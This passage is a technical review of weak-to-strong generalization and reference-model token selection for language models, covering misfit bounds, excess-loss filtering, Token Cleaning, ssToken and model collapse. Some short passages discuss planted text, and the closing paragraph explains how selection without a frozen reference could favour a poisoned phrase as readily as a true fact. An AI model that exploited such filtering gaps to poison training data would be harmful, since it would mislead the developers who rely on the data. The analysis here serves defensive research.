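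For a small case, take four equally common inputs whose true value is always 2, and a student that can learn only a single constant. Each of these supervisors has an error of 1:

| Supervisor's labels | Student learns | Misfit | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The student corrects exactly the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent. For example, if the supervisor's estimates are always too high by the same amount, the student learns the whole error because it can represent a constant offset.

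A student flexible enough to match every label, as a large model may be, has no misfit, so the theorem does not guarantee it any gain. The student in the one-context model was this flexible, since it could match the reference exactly. Burns and colleagues likewise expect plain fine-tuning on unlimited data to produce perfect imitation. The gains they measured therefore depended on finite data and short training, as well as on what the student had already learned.

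The student's misfit with its teacher corresponds to a gain in accuracy only if the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles in their simulations, the plots were mirror images of the originals, and the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show which model is right. The larger model isn't always stronger either, since with little pretraining data, their 2-layer network learned better features than their 8-layer one.

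They also tested the result on predicting the physical properties of molecules, where the truth may not lie in the student's set. A more general version of the theorem covers this case by adding error terms for imperfect features and limited data. The gain followed the misfit closely, but on one dataset, on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, it was smaller than the misfit for all eight supervisors. With the best supervisor, the simple inequality would limit the student's error to at most 0.90, but the actual error was 1.07.

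Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result from squared error to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, which language models train on. When the learnable set isn't convex, as in most practical cases, they analyse weighted combinations of $k$ strong models and get a similar result with an additional error that vanishes as $k$ grows.

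### Correcting wrong labels through their neighbours

Misfit measures how much the student fails to copy from its supervisor, but it doesn't explain what in the data would stop the student from copying. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, look for the explanation in the examples surrounding each error. Their supervisor labels some examples and abstains on the rest. They assume that, within each true class, it is wrong on fewer than half of the examples it labels.

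They make two further assumptions. The first is that the student is robust, which in the simplest version means that it gives the same label to an example and its neighbours, such as paraphrases of a text. The second is that the data expand, which means that any large enough group of examples that the supervisor labelled correctly and the student gets right has neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. With an expansion of $c=0.8$, if the group makes up 90 per cent of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours make up more than 72 per cent of the wrongly labelled ones. A robust student gives those neighbours the right label too. To copy the supervisor's errors there, it would also have to get the correctly labelled neighbours wrong, which would raise its training loss.

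If $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate on a class, $f$ the student, $y$ the true label and $\tilde y$ the supervisor's, the bound for that class is

$$\text{err}(f,y)\ \le\ \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,P(\text{student not robust})+\text{err}(f,\tilde y)+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20 per cent of examples, the student is robust everywhere and disagrees with the supervisor on 18 per cent of examples, and $c$ is 0.8. The student's true error is then at most 14 per cent. If $c$ drops to 0.5, the bound rises to 23 per cent and no longer guarantees that the student improves on the supervisor.

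In one experiment by Lang and colleagues, the student corrected its supervisor's errors on negative movie reviews but not on positive ones. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise abstained. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text encoder. On negative reviews, the measured expansion was 0.85 and the student cut the error from 11 per cent to 4. On positive reviews, the expansion was 0.50 and the error rose from 33 per cent to 35.

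The choice of student also mattered, because a model that only counts words could reproduce the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", without learning anything else.

A second theorem covers examples that the supervisor left unlabelled. With two classes, a robust student and the best possible expansion, a perfect student would disagree with a supervisor that mislabels 20 per cent of its examples on that 20 per cent. If the student is wrong on a share $e$ of the unlabelled examples, its mistakes spread to labelled neighbours, where they add disagreement on the correctly labelled 80 per cent and remove it on the other 20. Total disagreement is then $0.2+0.6e$, so if it is 26 per cent, $e$ is 10 per cent. In the movie experiment, the student's error was 16 per cent on unlabelled negative reviews and 29 per cent on unlabelled positive ones, although it had trained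 on neither.

These conditions help identify which of the supervisor's blind spots would persist in the student. If a supervisor gets a date wrong in one phrasing but right in most others, the correct paraphrases can help the student learn the right one, but if it gets the date wrong in every phrasing, the student has no correct neighbours to learn from. An obscure fact that appears only once has hardly any neighbours.

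### When the labels come from the world

In filtering, the reference model chooses the examples, but the answers come from whoever wrote the text. *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) also separates choosing examples from labelling them. It starts with unlabelled examples and a surrogate model that predicts labels better than chance. The researchers use the surrogate's predictions to choose which examples to keep, then obtain the actual labels for those examples and train the student on them. A bad surrogate can select examples that aren't worth labelling, but the student never trains on the surrogate's predicted labels.

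Their analysis lets the number of examples grow while the number of parameters stays fixed. A simple case is a student that estimates the slope of a line from noisy points spread evenly over an interval centred on zero. Points farther from zero give more information about the slope. By their formulas, keeping only the half of the points farthest from zero raises the expected squared error of the slope by 14 per cent compared with using all the data, whereas keeping a random half doubles it.

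Kolossov and colleagues prove that training on a selected subset can beat training on the full sample in some cases where the student's family of models cannot represent the true relationship exactly. For a standard class of models that can represent it, they show that unweighted selection cannot beat the full sample in this regime.

The surrogate doesn't have to be a good model to select data well. In an image-classification experiment with 34,345 examples, a surrogate trained on 1,472 images selected data about as well as one trained on 14,720. Kolossov and colleagues report that the less accurate surrogate sometimes selects better. They explain that a developer who doesn't fully trust the surrogate should choose data that would suit the worst case among the possibilities close to its predictions, instead of treating those predictions as true.

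An invented example shows how that can happen. A developer has 100 labels to spend on estimating how often the answer is "yes" in two groups, where the true rates are 50 and 90 per cent. The best plan gives more labels to the group whose answers vary more. One surrogate estimates 99 per cent for the second group, which implies that its answers hardly vary, so the group gets 17 labels. Another surrogate estimates 80 per cent, which is slightly further from the truth, and the group gets 44. The sum of the two expected squared errors is 0.0083 with the first surrogate and 0.0065 with the second. The first surrogate does worse, even though its estimate is closer, because it is overconfident. This gives some support to letting a small reference choose text for a larger student, but only where the reference has no influence on the answers.

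Which examples the surrogate picks also matters. Kolossov and colleagues find that choosing examples the surrogate is uncertain about works well in a broad range of settings, the opposite of the entropy rule Lin and colleagues used. But when the number of parameters grows along with the data, easier examples are sometimes better. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) develops a theory of this trade-off for an imperfect judge that selects by difficulty and correctness. It derives the conditions, in terms of data size and quality, under which a small curated set gives a lower test error than the full one, and confirms the predictions on ImageNet, a standard image dataset. The theory also offers an explanation of why researchers training language models on mathematics have succeeded with contradictory strategies.

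Keeping only easy examples can limit a model's accuracy on harder ones, even if every label is correct. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to chess puzzles below a chosen difficulty rating, with cut-offs between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as models with no chess fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On the text benchmarks, the researchers kept only examples that small models could already answer and held the number of examples constant. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, although large models trained on easy ones often did well.

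The experiment on the text benchmarks is closer to reference-model filtering than the paper's main experiments, because smaller models' performance determined which examples were kept, and the labels were true. The chess puzzle ratings came from human players' attempts, not from a model, but the chess results suggest that under a soft capability ceiling, the student would surpass the level of the selected material but might gain nothing on the hardest problems.

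### Filters that look at the answer

The analysis by Kolossov and colleagues assumes that the parameters that best fit the selected data also best fit all the data. A text filter can easily break this condition, and then part of the student's error remains however much data it gets. Choosing examples by their inputs alone can satisfy the condition, at least when the student can represent the true relationship between inputs and answers, but choosing them by their answers generally changes which answer the data support.

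*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* covers both kinds of rule, which it calls label-agnostic and label-aware. Entropy scoring is label-agnostic and excess loss is label-aware. A label-aware rule can remove correct examples as well as errors.

A little arithmetic shows how much harm that can do. Let a filter keep sound passages with probability $a$ and unsound ones with probability $b$. Then

$$\text{odds of sound text after filtering}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

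If 80 per cent of the passages on some question are sound, the odds that a passage is sound are 4 to 1. A filter that keeps sound passages twice as often as unsound ones raises the odds to 8 to 1. A filter with a blind spot on the question keeps both equally often and leaves the odds at 4 to 1, so the student still trains mostly on sound passages. Even a filter that keeps unsound passages twice as often as sound ones leaves odds of 2 to 1.

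When a reference model can't tell right answers from wrong ones on a subject, filtering with it leaves the student with whatever mix the corpus contains. If most people who wrote on the subject were right, the student can learn a distinction that the reference never made. If the reference wrote the labels instead and preferred the wrong answer, the student would train only on the wrong answer.

The calculation is different for planted text, because an attacker can choose a subject that no sound text covers. The formula also describes a single pass with a fixed filter, but when the filter selects by excess loss, $a$ and $b$ change as the student learns. A hard cut-off on the reference's loss can set $a$ to zero.

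### Selection over many rounds

A filter applied to a fixed human corpus starts with the same mix of good and bad text each time. But when a model trains on its own outputs, the text selected in one round determines what the model produces in the next. Without selection, quality can fall from one generation to the next, which researchers call model collapse. This is partly due to chance, because an answer missing from one round's sample is unlikely to appear in later rounds.

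*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting among a model's outputs can prevent model collapse, and examines when this works. The verifier (whatever does the selecting) only has to choose among the outputs, so it may succeed even where it couldn't have produced the answer itself.

However, a small verifier bias that hardly matters in a single pass over human text can accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on its own accepted answers. Suppose a model gives a right answer four times as often as a wrong one, and the verifier is 1.2 times as likely to accept the wrong one. After one round, the odds of a right answer fall only from 4 to 3.3. If the model then reproduces the accepted mixture and the process repeats, the odds fall by the same factor each round, and after eight rounds the wrong answer is more common.

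The damage may not show at first. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) separates near-term improvements from long-term convergence, and a simple calculation (not the paper's own) illustrates why they can point in different directions. The true value of some quantity is 10, the model's average estimate is 8, and the verifier accepts answers close to 11, which is the value it treats as correct. Each round of selection and retraining moves the model halfway towards 11:

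| Round | Model's average estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| Long run | 11 | 1 |

The model is better than its verifier after the second round and then gets worse, until it shares the verifier's error. If it had started at 13, it would have improved in every round and still stopped at 11. A developer who watched only the first two rounds would see clear progress in either case. The verifier's scores would not help the developer choose when to stop, because they would keep improving as the model approached 11.

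Repetition isn't harmful in itself. In the chess experiments, Burns and colleagues passed labels up a chain of models, with each student labelling data for the next larger one, and the largest students recovered more of the performance gap than when they learned directly from the smallest supervisor. The chain helped only slightly in preliminary tests on the text benchmarks, and not at all in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Each new student in the chain added its own pretraining, whereas the model in the table gains no new source of knowledge after the first round, so over time it comes to reflect only the verifier's judgments.

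## Experiments with a frozen reference: does the student overtake it?

A frozen reference should be easier to surpass than a weak supervisor, because it doesn't write the answers the student trains on. Checking this requires three scores on the same test: the reference's, the student's after training on selected data, and an identical student's after training on all the data. Few experiments report all three. A large student beating a small reference proves little if the student would have scored higher without the filter.

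### Image classifiers with small references

Mindermann and colleagues tested their rule on seven datasets, five of images and two of sentences. At each step they usually scored 320 examples by excess loss and trained the student on the top 32.

The largest dataset was Clothing-1M, which has over a million pictures of clothes from the web with unreliable labels. The reference was a small network trained from scratch on a tenth of the pictures, with an accuracy of 62.2 per cent. A larger student reached 70 per cent with ordinary training and 72 per cent with selection. The student had also been pretrained on another large image collection, unlike the reference, so most of its ten-point lead did not come from selection. But selection still raised the student's accuracy by 2 points and did not pull it down towards the reference's level.

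Selection also cut the number of training steps. The student needed 2 passes through the data to match the best accuracy that ordinary training reached in 50. Across five network designs, all trained with the same reference model, the average speed-up was 18-fold.

On three smaller image datasets, Mindermann and colleagues swapped a reference with the same architecture as the student for a network that had 21 times fewer parameters and was 7 to 11.5 points less accurate than the student. The students learned at least as quickly with the weaker reference. The researchers' explanation is that even a poor classifier has a high loss on mislabelled examples, so the rule still skips them.

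The scoring rule mattered much more. Mindermann and colleagues also tried keeping the pictures with the lowest reference loss, ignoring the student's loss. On Clothing-1M that student finished at 48 per cent accuracy, 22 points below ordinary training and 14 below the reference. So a filter can leave a student worse than its reference, though the cause here was probably the repetition of easy pictures rather than the reference's mistakes.

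To see how selection by excess loss copes with wrong labels, they changed 10 per cent of the labels at random in three datasets of small photographs:

| Dataset | Ordinary training, original labels | Selection, original labels | Ordinary training, 10% changed | Selection, 10% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 91% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 61% | 50% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 80% | 83% | 78% | 82% |

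The wrong labels cost ordinary training 2 to 4 points and selection at most 1.

The comparison favors selection, though, because half of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images were used only to train the reference. The student that used selection benefited from those images indirectly, through the reference's scores, while the other student did not. In another experiment, the students trained on every image, and each of two references scored the half it had not trained on. The advantage of selection on CIFAR-100 with its original labels then fell from 7 points to 0.3, although the larger training set may also have left less room for improvement.

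Mindermann and colleagues also ran a harder test than random errors, using handwritten digits. They took the four classes that a trained model most often confused and changed half of their labels, turning half of the 2s into 5s, for example. Selection by excess loss still worked well, while rules that favoured examples with a high loss got worse. The paper describes adding these errors to the training images, and the reference learned from a separate set. If that set was clean, the reference had learned to tell 2s from 5s. Testing the effect of a blind spot in the reference would require one that had learned the same confusion.

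Mindermann and colleagues also tested the rule on images that were correctly labelled but rare. They kept all the images from 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and only 6 per cent of those from the other classes. The rule chose somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did, because the reference had seen few like them. They measured what the rule selected, not the student's accuracy on the rare classes. Still, the result is a small example of how gaps in a reference's training data can affect what the student is trained on, even when every label is correct.

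### Whether selection saves computation

Mindermann and colleagues counted passes through the data, not hours. Each pass takes more computation with selection, because the student has to score ten examples for every one it trains on. Scoring an example takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so scoring ten takes over three times as much as training on the one selected. They assumed that spare machines could do the scoring in parallel. Even without that assumption, selection matched ordinary training on Clothing-1M with 2.7 times less computation, including the computation for the reference.

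In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour, Key and colleagues found no such saving for language models. They trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, for the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics card. Every method had to finish within its budget, with the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) falling on schedule until the end. A model usually performs best only once the learning rate has fallen all the way, so stopping the ordinary run partway makes it look worse than it is. For selection, they counted scoring each batch with the student towards its budget, but not training the reference or running it over the data.

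After 24 hours, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.10 on unseen web text, and selection by excess loss reached 2.16. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, ordinary training scored 78.3 and selection scored 77.8, a difference within the variation between runs. The gap was wider after 6 hours, at 77.1 against 75.7. Selection didn't lower the loss on either of two other corpora.

Kaddour and colleagues then stopped counting the time spent on scoring and let the student take as many training steps as the baseline, which took about 5.3 times as long. The student's loss was slightly better than the baseline's (2.19 against 2.21), but its GLUE score was still lower (77.2 against 77.8). So scoring time wasn't the only problem, since the examples the rule chose were hardly more useful than random ones.

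This result is far from the one on Clothing-1M, and the setup may explain part of the gap. The reference learned from a random sample of text, so its scores did not favor better writing. The rule also ranked whole sequences of 128 tokens, which averages the scores of useful and useless tokens together.

Fan and Jaggi got a similarly small effect when they ranked text separately within each source. They used a model of 82 million parameters to order the training text for a student of 124 million. The best order lowered the student's average loss from 3.810 to 3.794, and reversing the order raised it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, both orders beat the baseline's 22.9 per cent, and both reached 26.9 at best. Guessing would give 25, so these scores don't show which order taught the student more.

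### Curated mathematics

Lin and colleagues changed both of those features and reported far larger gains. They trained each reference on curated text, making three passes through half a billion tokens, and they scored single tokens. Their students started from two existing general models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. They ran each student through about 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, but computed the loss only on the selected 60 or 70 per cent. For comparison, they trained the same models with the loss on every token.

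| Test | Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion: average of nine tests | 13.4 | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| 1.1 billion: GSM8K (school word problems) | 2.9 | 6.4 | 29.8 |
| 1.1 billion: MATH (competition problems) | 3.2 | 2.4 | 14.0 |
| 1.1 billion: MMLU, science and technical subjects | 16.1 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| 7 billion: average of nine tests | 52.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 |
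| 7 billion: GSM8K | 41.2 | 42.9 | 66.9 |
| 7 billion: MATH | 11.6 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| 7 billion: MMLU, science and technical subjects | 49.5 | 52.6 | 54.6 |

Training the smaller student for several more passes through the web pages raised its average score to 40.9. The larger student came within about 2 points of DeepSeekMath, a model of the same size trained on 500 billion tokens.

These gains outweigh the extra computation that selection requires. The student has to process unselected tokens anyway, since they stay in the text as context, so ranking them adds almost no computation. (For the same reason, training on 40 per cent fewer tokens does not cut computation by 40 per cent.) The reference model adds more. Training it takes three passes through half a billion tokens, or 1.5 billion in total, and scoring 14 billion web tokens takes roughly as much computation as training on 4.7 billion.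 Together these add about 40 per cent to a run of 15 billion tokens, though other students can reuse the scores. Lin and colleagues report that selection reached the baseline's accuracy 5 to 10 times faster.

The gains from selection varied widely between tests. The smaller student gained 23 to 32 points on four sets of word problems, including GSM8K, but only 1.7 on the MMLU subjects. The larger student's score on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, rose from 65.6 to 84.4, but that test has just 32 questions.

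One possible reason for this pattern is that the curated text resembles some of the tests more than others. It includes MetaMath, a set of mathematical questions and answers written with GPT models. Lin and colleagues also used the loss on MetaMath to track progress on downstream tasks, and that loss should fall as the student becomes more like a reference model trained on MetaMath. They do not report how similar the curated text is to the test questions. The more similar it is, the more of the gain could come from selecting web pages written in the style of the tests.

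The advantage shrank after further training, too. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of each student on 69,000 worked solutions that use outside tools. The lead from selection fell from 24 points to 3.8 on GSM8K for the larger student, and from 11.6 to 2.2 on MATH for the smaller one. The tools make the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that the students trained without selection could easily learn part of what they had missed later.

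Lin and colleagues also tried the method on general text. They trained a reference on 1.9 billion tokens from open instruction datasets and used it to select from 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. TinyLlama had already been trained on most of this material, but selection still raised its average on 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points compared with training on all the tokens. The largest gains, over 10 points, were in code and mathematics.

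None of the paper's tables gives a score for the references trained on curated text, so the main experiments don't test the capability ceiling. The student averaged 38.1 on the nine tests. If the smaller reference would have averaged 45, the student was still catching up with it, as the one-context model predicts for a cut-off of zero. If the reference would have averaged 30, the student had overtaken it by about 8 points. A high score is plausible for a small model trained for three passes over half a billion tokens of well-chosen mathematics. The tables also include no student trained on both the web pages and the curated text, so they don't show whether the curated text was more useful as a filter than as ordinary training data.

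### A reference trained on the same web pages

Lin and colleagues report the reference's score in the experiments where they assumed that no curated text was available. The reference was TinyLlama trained on all of OpenWebMath, so it is also the baseline for ordinary training. The students started from the same base model and were given the same pages, but trained only on tokens selected by the reference's loss, its entropy or both.

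The reference averaged 21.5 on six mathematics tests, and the best student, which used both rules, averaged 24.8. The students had no more parameters than the reference, no better starting point and no text that it had not seen. The reference was trained on every timestamp and garbled formula in that text, but its scores were used to filter such material out of the students' training.

How much the students kept made a difference:

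| Share of tokens kept | Average, by reference loss | Average, by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the reference itself) | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 90% | 23.4 | 23.2 |
| 80% | 23.4 | 23.3 |
| 70% | 23.9 | 23.0 |
| 60% | 23.0 | 23.4 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 19.8 |

When they kept 50 per cent of the training tokens, both students finished below their reference. A shortage of tokens might explain this, although reducing the share from 90 per cent to 60 had barely lowered their scores. The table doesn't include a student that kept a random half, which would have settled the question. Scores also didn't fall on every benchmark: at 50 per cent, the student filtered by entropy scored 5.8 on MATH, more than double the reference's 2.6, while the score on MAWPS, a set of easier word problems, fell from 47.7 to 42.5.

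Lin and colleagues tried 21 settings, including combinations of the two rules, and 19 of them beat the reference by 1.1 to 3.3 points. That consistency is the best evidence in the paper against a hard capability ceiling, but all 21 comparisons use the same reference, with one score each and no error bars. If the reference's training run happened to go badly, every student would look good beside it. The figure of 24.8 is also probably a little too high, because it is the highest of 21 results on the tests used to compare them.

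A follow-up used the same reference to select from Proof-Pile-2, a mathematical corpus of 55 billion tokens that includes OpenWebMath. Training on all of it gave an average score of 24.7, and training on the selected tokens gave 26.5. The student finished 5 points above its reference. The additional data contributed 3.2 points and selection contributed 1.8. The reference was therefore useful on text outside its own training data.

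None of these students used excess loss, since the scores came from the reference alone. They still did well, which suggests that at 60 per cent or above, most of what these rules removed mattered little for these tests.

### A small reference and a larger student

Lin and colleagues used TinyLlama, a reference with 1.1 billion parameters, to select tokens for Llama 2, a student with 7 billion, again from 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath. This experiment is the closest to how a developer might want to use the method. Llama 2 averaged 31.4 on the nine tests before this training, 43.5 after training on every token and 44.4 after training on the selected 70 per cent.

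The small reference clearly did not pull the student down. If selection made a student imitate its reference, we would expect a large drop here, because TinyLlama is a much weaker model that starts at 13.4, and even the best TinyLlama student in the paper reached only 40.9. But this reference's score is again missing, so we don't know whether, or by how much, the student beat it. With enough curated training, the reference could conceivably have scored above the student's 44.4.

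The small reference didn't help much either. Selection added 0.9 points, compared with 10.4 when Mistral had a reference of its own size. More than half of the net gain came from one set of word problems, SVAMP, where the score rose from 50.3 to 55.5. The score on the MMLU subjects fell from 41.6 to 38.2. With one run of each kind, 0.9 points could easily be chance.

The small gain has several possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. A small reference model may be too weak to identify which tokens a larger model can learn from. Llama 2 and TinyLlama also have different training histories, so the gap between their losses on a token may reflect those histories as much as the token's value, whereas Mistral and its reference started out identical. The student may also have had less to gain, but this seems unlikely because Mistral started from a higher score and gained more.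 Repeating the selection with small references of different sizes would help separate these explanations, especially if each reference's score were reported.

The experiment does support a distinction between a ceiling on the student's performance and a limit on the reference's usefulness. The student could draw on knowledge from its own pretraining and from the web pages, and it improved by about 13 points. Only a small part of that improvement depended on the reference's judgement.

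### The text that students skipped

All of these experiments count correct answers, so they are evidence only about the capability ceiling and don't test discernment. The mislabelled images come closest to testing it, but the reference could generally recognise those errors.

Discernment may not improve along with test scores, since the student's loss on unselected tokens rose. Lin and colleagues compared accuracy on GSM8K and MATH with the student's losses at five points during training. Accuracy improved as the student got better at the selected tokens, and they concluded that learning the unselected ones may do harm. But all these quantities change steadily during training, so five points from one run can't show that getting worse at the unselected tokens helped. Lin and colleagues themselves suggest that keeping some ordinary training on general text and code might prevent the student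 from specialising too far.

They also looked at which tokens the rule picked late in training. The student had predicted these tokens fairly well early on but had since become worse at them. They interpret this as the student first dealing with the tokens that offer the most room for learning. But the one-context model suggests that some of the late selections may be sound tokens that the student has forgotten, and others may be errors that it has rightly learned to reject. Sorting the late selections into sound and unsound text would show how many there were of each.

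### Larger runs and repetitions

Lin and colleagues did not test students above 7 billion parameters or runs above 100 billion tokens. They acknowledge that very large models trained on very large corpora might learn to concentrate on useful text without help. The document-filtering experiments described at the start also suggest this.

*ESLM* (2025) reran the method as a baseline for another way of selecting tokens, with models of 124, 350 and 774 million parameters. Training a high-quality reference is expensive, so these experiments used the final checkpoints of ordinarily trained models. Such a reference was not trained to favor curated text, so the excess loss mainly marks tokens the student would have learned anyway by the end of ordinary training. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about curated references, whichever method wins. *ssToken* treats the advantage of reference-based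 selection over training on all tokens as well established, but calls for more practical and flexible methods.

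## Experiments that update the reference or do without one

A frozen reference does not learn with the student, so its scores can become less useful as the student improves. Researchers have tried replacing the reference during training, comparing the student with its own earlier state, and scoring text with the student alone. Two of the main studies tested such methods in fine-tuning, where a pretrained model learns from examples of instructions and responses. Only the response tokens count towards the loss, and selection removes some of them.

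### Replacing the reference in rounds

Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, compared a fixed reference with one they replaced in rounds. Both versions score a token by how much better the reference predicts it than the base model, the model before fine-tuning:

$$\text{Score}(x_i)=\mathcal{L}_{base}(x_i)-\mathcal{L}_{ref}(x_i)$$

This is excess loss with the student's loss held at its starting value.

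The researchers took 50,000 examples from five public instruction datasets and fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 of them to make the first reference. In the fixed version, that reference scores the whole pool, and the base model trains on the top 60 per cent of tokens. In the other version, the reference scores the next 10,000 examples, trains on the tokens it selected, and then scores the next batch. The last reference is the finished student, so the model that learns is also the judge. (The paper's text keeps the base model as the comparison throughout, while its algorithm listing uses the previous reference.)

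The baseline, the method of Lin and colleagues, keeps the same share of tokens in every example instead of ranking the whole pool together. These are the averages on seven tests:

| Base model | Frozen reference itself | Student, all tokens | Student, frozen reference, ranked per example | Student, frozen reference, ranked across pool | Student, reference replaced in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
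| LLaMA, 3 billion | 48.79 | 49.87 | 51.46 | 51.98 | 53.00 |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 55.10 | 56.70 | 58.55 | 58.90 | 59.20 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 53.85 | 54.12 | 53.60 | 55.20 | 55.00 |

This experiment reports the reference's own score, which most experiments with a frozen reference don't. With ranking across the pool, the student beat its frozen reference by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Part of that lead came from training on five times as many examples as the reference, but the student also beat one trained on all the tokens by 1.1 to 2.2 points. Selection by a weaker model therefore improved the student beyond what the extra data did, which is good evidence against a hard capability ceiling.

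Replacing the reference added much less. The full method beat the baseline by 0.65 to 1.54 points, but part of that margin came from ranking tokens across the pool. Compared with keeping the reference frozen and ranking tokens the same way, replacing it raised the score by 1.0 points on the smaller LLaMA model and 0.3 on the larger, and lowered it by 0.2 on Mistral. Pang and colleagues don't report how much scores varied across repeated runs, so differences this small could be chance.

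Their theory explains why they expected a fixed reference to help only so much. Let $\eta$ be the share of tokens that the filter wrongly keeps or drops, and $M$ the number of training tokens. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error}\ \le\ \eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{M}}$$

More data shrinks only the second term, and a fixed reference doesn't change $\eta$. If a filter keeps 60 per cent of the pool's roughly 16 million response tokens and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound favours filtering once the filter lowers $\eta$ by about 0.02 percentage points. Whether the bound favours filtering therefore depends almost entirely on $\eta$, which nobody measured. The result also doesn't prove a ceiling, because an upper bound can stop falling while the actual error continues to fall.

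The same theory suggests how a student that judges for itself could entrench its errors. The student selects useful tokens and improves in subjects where the first reference is good, but where the reference is poor, it may select the wrong tokens, train on them and get worse. Pang and colleagues call this widening gap a Matthew effect.

Their scores show some signs of it. Over four rounds, the smaller LLaMA model rose from 45.5 to 51.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but fell from 57.3 to 56.2 on MMLU. The larger LLaMA model's MMLU score also fell, dropping in every round to end at 65.1. The smaller and larger students trained on all the tokens scored 56.9 and 65.8 on MMLU, so fine-tuning on this data doesn't by itself explain the decline. The losses are small, though, and Mistral's MMLU score hardly changed.

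A more capable reference didn't reliably help either. Pang and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter student an 8-billion-parameter chat model as its reference. The chat model scored 68.2 on MMLU, 11 points above the original reference, but under the baseline method the student's score stayed at about 57. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in many languages, the chat model scored only 21.6 and its student 39.4, while the original reference scored 41.2 and its student 53.6. Both students far outscored their references, but the one whose reference was better at the task scored about 14 points higher than the other. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chat model, despite its higher overall ability, may be no better than the original reference on the kind of text in the pool.

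### Comparing the student with its own past

The method in *ssToken* saves the cost of training a reference. It keeps a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, called the history model, and scores each token by how much the student has improved on it:

$$\text{REL}(x_i)=\mathcal{L}_{his}(x_i)-\mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x_i)$$

Retrospective excess loss (REL) uses the current student as the reference. A token's score therefore rises as the student learns it, and the rule selects it more, whereas with ordinary excess loss the score falls and the rule selects other tokens.

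At the start of training the two models are identical and the score is useless. The method therefore adds a measure based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. For each response token, it adds up the weights $A_{ij}^{(h)}$ on the tokens of the prompt, then averages over the $H$ attention heads in one of the model's deeper layers:

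$$\text{Attn}(x_i)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{j\in \text{prompt}}A_{ij}^{(h)}$$

The idea is that a token which draws heavily on the instruction matters more for following it. The method rescales the loss scores in each response to run from 0 to 1, combines the two measures,

$$\text{Score}(x_i)=\gamma\,\text{REL}_{scaled}(x_i)+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Attn}(x_i)$$

with $\gamma=0.5$, and trains on the top-scoring share of tokens in each response.

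The experiments used 50,000 examples from the same five datasets and kept 60 per cent of the tokens, or 80 per cent for the largest model. These are the averages on ten tests:

| Base model | All tokens | Frozen reference | History only | Attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 3 billion | 50.35 | 51.65 | 52.02 | 51.31 | 52.50 |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 57.49 | 59.01 | 58.61 | 57.80 | 59.44 |
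| Qwen, 7 billion | 59.73 | 58.49 | not given | not given | 60.48 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 64.50 | 64.80 | 64.63 | 65.62 | 65.84 |

The combined method beat the frozen reference by 0.4 to 2.0 points. Using the student's history alone gained 0.4 points on the smallest model and lost 0.4 and 0.2 on the other two. So the advantage depends on the attention measure, and a student's own progress is not clearly a better guide than a frozen reference. The paper does not report the spread across runs, and the smaller differences may be chance.

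The history model can also move. An optional step updates it as a running average of its own parameters and the student's:

$$\theta_{his}^{t}=\alpha\,\theta_{his}^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta^{t}$$

Updating the reference model brought no noticeable gain on a dataset of this size, so every reported run used the fixed base model. *ssToken* suggests that updating might help more in longer training, but this remains untested.

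Doing without an outside reference also removes a safeguard. Suppose the history model gives the new true fact and the planted phrase from the earlier example a probability of 0.001 each. If both appear often enough for the student to raise their probabilities to 0.1, both score ln 100, or 4.6, and the rule starts to favour them. A frozen reference that had seen neither would have held both back. The student can now learn new facts, but it can learn planted text just as easily. The attention measure probably wouldn't distinguish the two, since a wrong answer can draw on the question as much as a right one.

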